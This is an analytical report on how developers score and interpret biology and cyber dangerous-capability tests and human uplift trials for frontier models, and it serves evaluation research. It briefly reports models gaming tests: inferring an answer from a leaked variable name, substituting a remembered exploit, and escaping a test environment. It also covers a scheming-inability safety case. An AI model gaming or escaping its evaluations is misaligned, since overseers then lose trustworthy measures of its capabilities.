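When testers use a model that can refuse, they have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a test has *n* questions, and the model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*. The raw score is *c*/*n*, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI also reports (*c* + *r*)/*n*, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tested Astra before release, leaves refusals out and reports *c*/(*n* − *r*).

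The choice determined whether Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on a test of tacit knowledge that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on things people normally learn by doing the work or from someone who has. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra's raw score was 63.33% and its adjusted score was 90.00%, which is consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers.

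| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Compared with the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 38/60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Leave out | 38/44 | 86.4% | Above |
| Count as correct | 54/60 | 90.0% | Above |

Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would have given it about 4 more correct answers, for a total of 70%. Whether Astra would have shown expert-level tacit knowledge therefore depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused.

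Counting refusals as correct gives the most cautious result, because it gives the highest score the model could have got by answering every question. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered. But a model is more likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest.

The cautious method makes successive models harder to compare. If a new model is no better at biology than the last one but refuses more often, its adjusted score still rises. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training.

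### Biology tests for known threats

OpenAI uses four tests, including the tacit-knowledge test, to decide whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. All four cover laboratory skill and troubleshooting, the presumed bottleneck.

| Test | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
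| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on published procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Most common expert answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scored above the thresholds for the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, and below the threshold for ProtocolQA, however refusals are counted. It scored above the threshold for the tacit-knowledge test only when the score was adjusted for refusals. With three of the four adjusted scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but noted that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

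Strict grading helps explain the virologists' low average of 22.1%. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A virologist who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

OpenAI sets most of these thresholds near the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, to represent a strong specialist rather than an average one. With 12 experts, though, that percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. Anthropic uses the same virology test but compares its models with the experts' average score. Mythos 5 scored 56%, so it would have passed by either standard.

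Somewhat unexpectedly, Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, the other test of laboratory procedures. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench around unpublished procedures and mistakes that people learn to recognise through experience, so a model that mostly repeated published text should do worse on it.

Anthropic also ran two longer virology tasks in which the model had to plan a process with many steps, and considered a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first, below the older Mythos Preview's 0.81, and 0.91 on the second. Anthropic read the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote more briefly than Opus 4.7, another earlier model, and often skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric, so it did not consider the drop a loss of ability. The amount of detail in a model's answers can therefore determine whether it scores above 0.80. Anthropic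 reported in September that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks.

### Biology tests for novel threats

Directly testing whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for biology would be unsafe, so the company uses harmless research problems that require some of the same skills. Three of its four current tests are new and use unpublished results from laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | Astra's best result |
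|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus assemble | Spearman correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | *R*² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How viruses interact with host cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

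*R*² measures how much of the variation in the results the predictions explain, with 1 meaning all of it. Negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving a low probability to mutations that later appeared. Astra missed all four thresholds. It scored about the same as Sol on the first test (0.528 against 0.529) and only slightly higher on the third (0.45 against 0.43). OpenAI concluded that it did not need to classify Astra as Critical.

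The model's distance from the thresholds is less informative than it seems, because OpenAI found three of them difficult to set. It based those three partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. Passing all four would also not make a model able to design a dangerous pathogen, since prediction is only one part of design. The results are most useful as a sign that the model still lacks some of the necessary skills.

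In Anthropic's version of the virus-shell test, also from Dyno, a model passes if it uses reasoning alone to beat ESM-2, an openly available model trained on protein sequences. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has passed. OpenAI set a higher threshold for its version, more than twice ESM-2's score of 0.288. Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's version and Astra failed OpenAI's, but these results do not show that Mythos 5 is better at biology, because the two versions differ in their thresholds, the data the models receive and how the developers score them.

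Anthropic learned more by giving the models training data from a related virus, which could mislead them. Several earlier models did worse with this data than with none, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic took this as evidence of better scientific judgement and counted it among the strongest reasons to think the model might be near the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons.

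SecureBio's tests of Astra suggest that models' research skills may be improving faster than their knowledge. Astra scored about the same as Sol on one set of questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%). But when SecureBio had the models rebuild AI tools for biology from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

### Cyber tests

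Cyber tests are easier to grade because an exploit either works or doesn't. The tests differ mainly in how much help the model gets at the start and how far it must get to succeed. Anthropic ran three such tests on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, because the classifiers around Fable 5 block this kind of work.

| Test | What the model receives | Result that counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
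| CyberGym | A description of a known flaw | Reproducing the flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that another model found | A complete exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | A starting point in fully updated software, with no clue to any flaw | A crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | The same | Taking control of the program | 13 of about 830 targets | None |

The two models scored almost the same on CyberGym, but Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often on Firefox. Opus 4.8 often got partway to controlling the program, which earned half credit, but rarely completed the exploit. But on OSS-Fuzz, where Mythos 5 had to find a flaw for itself, it could usually make the program crash but took control of fewer than 2% of the targets.

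*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get from crashing a program to fully controlling it. It divides exploitation into 16 steps, or flags, in five tiers. A model starts by reaching the faulty code and making it misbehave, then gains increasing control over the program's memory, and finally runs code of its own choosing. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and for each one the model receives the fix, which shows where to look. The grader checks each flag automatically and repeats the exploit with the memory arranged differently, so that an exploit that works with only one arrangement fails.

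The way testers combine attempts affects the score here too. Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 flags per attempt, or 67% of the total. Pooling the flags from three attempts at each flaw raised its score to 78%. OpenAI pools five attempts and gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of them. Astra scored 100% by this method, so it succeeded at least once on every flaw, but not necessarily on every attempt.

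In May 2026, *ExploitBench* reported that the public models of the time could routinely cause crashes but could not reliably build the tools needed to get past the engine's internal protections. In June, Mythos 5 exploited more than half of the flaws to run its own code, and in September Astra achieved its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The test was meant to track an emerging ability, but after about four months it could no longer measure improvement.

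ExploitGym is harder because it gives no credit for partial progress. It tests models on 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model must break into a remote target and retrieve a secret, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. noze reports scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber ability, had Astra look for flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra also solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. Lower costs could matter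 as much as greater skill, since they let an attacker with a fixed budget try more targets.

In Irregular's tests, neither model successfully attacked a fully hardened target or solved any of the seven hardest challenges. But Astra broke into hardened software in attacks that OpenAI's own experts supervised. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it might have judged Astra below the Critical level.

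#### Simulated networks

An attacker who breaks into one program on an organisation's network still has to move from machine to machine, collect passwords and find the valuable data. AISI tests whether models can do this using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Anthropic published its results for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated business network called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. "Doing Life" is a similar network with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. No model had completed it, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other. Mythos 5 failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

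None of these networks has active defenders. The software records signs of intrusion, but nobody responds, so a noisy attack works as well as a quiet one. The model also starts inside the network with a clear objective. AISI concluded only that Mythos 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it has access to them. However, AISI expected that the model would have done better with a larger token budget.

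### How tests wear out and mislead

A test is saturated when better models no longer get noticeably better scores. Anthropic no longer runs Cybench, once a standard set of hacking exercises, because it is saturated. OpenAI has retired two tests that it used to assess High cyber ability and is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test.

A test can saturate at scores well below 100%. On the virology test, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 57%, 56% and 58%. Differences of this size may come from the software that runs the test. When Anthropic updated that software in 2026, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The test can still show that these models outperform the average virologist, but it cannot rank them.

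Contamination is a different problem, in which a model has already seen the answers or related material in training. It may partly explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, OpenAI gave the model a flaw from 2023, and it failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a 2024 flaw that also affected the old version of the software, exploited that instead, and received full credit. This is a real ability, since someone attacking outdated software could do the same, but the task was supposed to measure whether the model could exploit the flaw it was given.

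To test Astra without such memories, OpenAI made a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes the results as rates of full code execution, which exclude partial progress. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in its exploits, which shows that it was not relying only on memory.

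Sometimes a test reveals part of its own answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. But a variable name in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", and some intermediate versions of the model inferred the number from it. Knowing the number raises the chance of guessing the correct selection at random from about 3% (one of 31 possible selections of one or more candidates) to 20% (one of five). The released version of Astra scored 0.0%, so the hint did not inflate its result. OpenAI found the problem only by reading transcripts of the model's work, and retired the test.

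Graders can be wrong too. In another retired test, models designed DNA sequences and other AI models estimated how well the designs would work. A high score might have meant that a model had learned to exploit the graders' mistakes. Anthropic has a similar concern about a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past manufacturers' safety screening. The test's automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the results provide too little evidence of whether a design would be biologically viable.

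### Replacing them

Developers mostly replace tests that are no longer useful with material that no model can have seen. OpenAI's new biology tests use unpublished experiments, and SRE-Bench consists of 262 program files built from 19 privately written programs. For Sandbox Bench, OpenAI set 22 challenges in software resembling its internal systems. All but one are based on previously unknown flaws. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved 1. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software while it reports the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet check the test.

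OpenAI has also repaired some tests rather than discard them. It found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. It added an AI agent that examines how the model reached its answer and checks whether fixing that flaw stops the attack. OpenAI also used a new version of ExploitGym, a test its models had escaped from in July. The new version keeps the model offline throughout, which makes cheating harder and leaves fewer ways to escape.

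Tests of AI research ability have become less useful in the same way. Anthropic did not run its automated tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied more on how the model performed in its staff's daily work. OpenAI replaced older tests, including one with some unsolvable problems, with tasks closer to real research. In one of them, models try to fix 41 bugs that took OpenAI researchers hours or days to resolve. Astra fixed 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 and was below the indicative threshold for High.

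Each time developers replace a test, progress over time becomes harder to follow. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card, the company's 2025 biology tests for Claude Opus 4 included questions about biological weapons, a creative biology test and a set of short computational tasks. None of these was among the automated weapons-risk tests for Mythos 5 a year later. Test results also become outdated quickly. By 22 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported for it, and on 9 November the company announced another upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

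Even a new and well-made test measures a limited task that a machine can grade. It may miss a general improvement that makes biological research more productive, or overstate how much a model can help someone who doesn't know how to use it well. For models as capable as Mythos 5.1, Anthropic considers automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient. It also asks experts and non-experts to work with the model and judge how much it helps them.

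## Trials with people and expert assessments

A benchmark score measures a model working alone, but uplift depends on what a person can achieve with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that models scored 49% by themselves on one molecular biology test, while novices who could consult several models scored only 25%. The novices may have scored lower partly because they relied too little on the models' answers, which they had no good way to judge.

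A score also doesn't show what the person could have done without the model. In a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper the task was based on. There was no real difference between participants with AI, who scored 0.53 on average, and those without it, who scored 0.58. This result is weaker than the researchers' others because they accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, it illustrates how a capable model can add little when a person already has a good source.

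### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the attacker in the threat model and, ideally, assign them to the two groups at random. Without random assignment, the more skilled people might end up with the model, and researchers might mistake their skill for the model's effect. The control group can usually search the internet, because a real attacker could too.

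Keeping a control group away from AI has become difficult, since search engines now use it to answer many questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers blocked all known AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Four of the group's 76 members still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

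Graders should not know which participants had access to the model, because a grader who expects AI to help may mark its users generously. Hong and colleagues had two couriers collect samples from both groups and mix them before anyone assessed them. Participants always know which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this may affect how hard they try.

Researchers often report a trial's result as a risk ratio, the share of people who succeed with the model divided by the share who succeed without it. If 20% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the ratio is 2. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the model may have made no difference.

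In many trials, participants produce a written plan. Plans are fairly cheap to collect and nobody has to handle anything dangerous, but a grader can judge only whether a plan looks workable. In a laboratory trial, participants have to deal with dying cells, contaminated samples and equipment that doesn't match the instructions, and an instrument can then measure whether they succeeded.

### Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5

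Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5 were paper exercises. In one, five teams of three had to construct a biological scenario with catastrophic potential. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquiring and producing the agent. Close testing found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the uplift is the teams' own estimate of how much worse they would have done without the model. All five teams chose the same general class of agent. If they did so because of the model, the trial provides closer to one independent result than five.

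In a trial on novel chemical agents, ten chemists with PhDs worked independently, seven with the model and three, the control group, with only the internet. Outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reports that the uplift was mostly moderate and that the chemists with the model did significantly better than the controls, but it does not give either group's scores. The model made arithmetic errors and gave invented quantities in the same confident tone as sourced ones, so the chemists had to recalculate them to know which to trust. The planned attacks also relied on untested physics and had problems of scale that the model could not solve.

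With only three chemists in the control group, one unusually good or bad performer can change the group's average a great deal. A trial this small can still detect a very large effect. If all seven chemists with the model had outscored all three without it, chance alone would produce that result only once in 120 times, because there are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether the result was nearly that clear.

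#### The crop-protection exercise

Anthropic also tested whether biologists with the model could match world-leading specialists on a defensive problem. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an expert in language models to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans for scientific quality and feasibility.

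Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both measures. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 might be near its threshold for novel weapons.

If generalists and specialists had been equally good with the model, two generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five, so the ranking cannot show that generalists do better. Six teams are also too few to rule out a remaining advantage for specialists. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much it helped. The time saving depends on the graders' estimate of how long such work normally takes.

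But two generalist teams produced the best plans, so a strong result on this problem did not require a specialist. Small trials are better at showing that something can happen than how often it will. For a threshold about replacing rare experts, even a few successes are informative if the graders were right about the plans, though nobody has tested the plans by growing the rice.

#### Experts probing the model

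To red-team a model's capabilities, specialists try to get as much help from it as they can and then rate that help. Anthropic used its own experts and an outside panel from the consultancy Deloitte to test Mythos 5. Reviewers said the model made expert research faster and broader, and two biologists rated it at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist. Several experts said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

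The experts also found weaknesses that would be easy to miss in a test score. Mythos 5 tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. Its plans were optimistic, and it revised them only when reviewers objected. The Deloitte panel found that it often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. A novice who did not recognise the flaw could waste months on such a plan.

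These ratings have no control group, and the red-teamers graded the feasibility of their own scenarios. Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more, at least in chemistry. An expert's high rating may therefore be weak evidence of how much the same model would help a beginner.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. They had to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless task that uses some of the skills an attacker might need. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

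If the model had made no difference, its users would still have outperformed the control group by at least this much about 26% of the time by chance. After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had finished. The researchers give the control group's total as three of five, but they describe only two successes. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial does not show what novices could do alone.

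The researchers' observations of the volunteers were the more useful part of the pilot. In early runs, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Later volunteers found o1's written answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should focus on observing how a model helps, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests.

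Hong and colleagues instead ran a much larger trial, with a main outcome fixed in advance. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants had equipment and materials but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

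The 77 people in the AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without safety classifiers. Participants succeeded if they grew human cells, assembled DNA correctly and produced the virus. Four people in the AI group did all three (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%).

| | People | Models | What counted | Without AI | With AI | Effect (95% interval) |
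|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Correct answers to biology problems on a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | Whole experiment, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Risk ratio 3.0 (no interval reported) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

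The interval in the large trial is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the success rate they saw in the control group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

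The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the controls, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

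Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect in tasks done on a computer. Accuracy rose about 3.4 times with AI. The odds ratio was higher, at 4.16, because odds divide successes by failures. On the virology troubleshooting test that developers also give to their models, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts. One weakness is that the researchers only partly randomised the study, as ten of the 57 participants alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order.

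### Why the novices failed

Both studies used models from about the same time, so the contrast suggests that performance on biology questions is a poor guide to performance in the laboratory. One explanation is that the novices lacked skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users lost confidence in their models, while the participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

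*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on the trial's transcripts and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, a computer task that doesn't require manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials chose correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and another 4 were using the wrong method.

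That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on step was up to 41%, not the 21% that the original count implies. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. These models also handle badly written questions better. The 29 may already have been more capable than the others, so correct advice might not have helped everyone as much. Even so, the trial is weaker evidence than it first appeared that a lack of hands-on skill is a barrier.

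The thresholds for novices assume that a lack of hands-on experience is a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's cell-growing task partly supports this argument. Researchers had expected the task to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI completed it. However, few participants completed the whole sequence of tasks, and the trial gave them a working laboratory and all the materials.

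Experts had not predicted these results well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but the virologists' error is a reason to be cautious about any assessment that relies on specialists to predict how non-specialists will do.

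After learning the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues think the uplift could be larger. Neither laboratory trial used a model from 2026, and developers have since released more capable models than any in the table.

### Astra against real software

Experts can test cyber ability more directly, because they can attack a copy of a program on their own machines without harming anyone and find out at once whether the attack works. OpenAI had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, both with strong protections against attack. The company's experts supervised but gave no guidance.

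Astra took 29 hours to produce a working browser exploit and another 12 to make it work on the production build, the version that ordinary users run. The exploit got past the browser's outer protections, which Anthropic's Firefox test had left out, and gave Astra control of the computer. Astra also found several flaws in the operating system and within 12 hours had combined them into an exploit that gave a user with limited rights full control. The flaws in both products were previously unknown.

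OpenAI did not give a control group the same task, but it did not need one to show what Astra could do without a person guiding each step, which is the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns. The test is weaker evidence about uplift, because a skilled attacker might have found similar flaws without the model, and a novice might not know how to choose a target or set up the tools.

Two successes also cannot show how often Astra would defeat other hardened products. The supervised tests do show that such attacks are possible, and a single successful exploit for a widely used browser could do serious damage.

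### Slow, expensive and soon out of date

A company that has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it cannot wait for a trial like the one with novices. Astra's two exploits took 53 hours in total, while the novice trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and helped to run the trial. Developers launched four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 four months later.

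The trial cost $1.9 million. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology tests, at $2.9 million, although benchmarks are cheap to rerun. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. It proposes large trials about twice a year, which would test several models together and show how far developers can trust the quicker tests they run in between. This schedule would suit only models whose safeguards a company can still strengthen after release, which rules out open-weight models.

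For ethical reasons, trials must also use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that a task must stay harmless even when an untrained participant does it wrong. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate tasks, so someone who completed them all might still be unable to carry out a real project. Anthropic could not make the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced to test whether they would work.

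A trial can also underestimate a model because its participants haven't learned to use it well. Forty per cent of the AI group in the novice trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind may not have helped. But attackers would have longer than eight weeks, and other companies may build tools that make a model easier to use.

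Trials with experts would be even harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. The two laboratory trials tested only novices. Anthropic has evidence on people with PhDs, but it comes from plans that nobody has carried out.

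## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

After testing, a developer must decide from conflicting results whether the model has crossed the threshold. One genuine success may be enough to show that a model has a capability, since a model that has broken into a hardened browser can clearly do so. If the model failed, the developer can rule out the capability only by arguing that the model failed because it lacks the ability, and that testers would have found the ability if it were there.

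A model's repeated failure at an attack is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw it defeat two hardened products. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts. Testers who try ten times will see only failures about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), while an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers could make more attempts, but they would still learn only about the prompts and tools they used.

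A successful test result can also be misleading, for instance if the model remembered the answer or exploited a fault in the grader. Developers can often tell whether this happened by examining how the model succeeded. When a model fails, it is harder to tell what it would have done with a different prompt.

Developers can strengthen the case for ruling out a harm by identifying an ability that the harm requires and showing that the model lacks it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines such an argument about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly, and argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If a model does need both, lacking either is enough to rule out the harm,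 but the evidence that Gemini lacked one came from proxy tasks, which only approximate the real situation.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to this type of argument, including that a comparison with human skill could understate the risk because an AI system might use strategies no human would. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns developers about circular evidence, such as a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability being tested.

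### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, the threshold at which a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading weapons specialist. But the company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model might meet the threshold included the crop-protection exercise, in which generalists using the model outperformed specialists. Mythos 5 also handled misleading data about virus shells well, and experts described it as the strongest model they had evaluated.

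On the other hand, Anthropic cited two weaknesses reviewers saw across its exercises. The model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an approach the reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and tended to accept the user's framing and miss how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic added that AI systems usually do better on well-defined tests than in real work, and that getting the best science out of a model takes expertise in both language models and the relevant science.

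Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a team needs the specialist for. Anthropic looked at the right weaknesses if the team needs original ideas and sound judgement, but if it mainly needs deep knowledge of a narrow field, the crop-protection exercise suggests that the model can already supply some of that. The threshold covers everything from designing a weapon to deploying it, so a serious weakness at one stage could keep a model below the threshold.

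However, the team in this threat model includes people with recent PhDs, who could separate good ideas from speculation, as participants in the exercises had to. The team could also hire people skilled at using language models, as Anthropic did for the crop-protection exercise. The model's poor results with unskilled users are therefore much less reassuring about a well-funded team than about novices.

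Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs, but untested designs may still work, so the lack of testing is not evidence that the model is weak. Reviewers did find faults, including invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompts could fix these two, so they are weak reasons to conclude that the model lacks the capability. The decision rests mainly on the model's originality and judgement, and Anthropic makes no such prediction about those.

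The evidence supports the conclusion that nobody has shown Mythos 5 replacing a leading specialist from start to finish, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the model could not do so. Anthropic thinks that replacing world-class experts may now be possible in a few areas, and that the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel biological weapon. The second finding would have mattered more under the wording used until May, which covered significant help.

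Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, again "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the decision depended mostly on the model's shortcomings in exercises with people, including weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. If the next model does better in those exercises, Anthropic will lose its main argument for ruling out CB-2.

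### Astra and Critical cyber ability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The model's early results were strong enough that the company could no longer argue convincingly that it lacked this ability. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and believed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inconclusive because of possible contamination, but the model also did much better than Sol on OpenAI's version of the benchmark, which used newer flaws. The most direct evidence came from attacks on a real browser and operating system. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents at once in these tests, but did not allow the company's experts to suggest ideas or steer the research.

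This evidence fits the definition of Critical fairly well. A model can qualify by building exploits for many hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes Astra in similar terms. But OpenAI itself reported only two successes against hardened products, so "many" is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one because the experts gave Astra no special knowledge of either product. A model can also qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra was given little more than a goal, but it attacked single products in a laboratory rather than a defended organisation.

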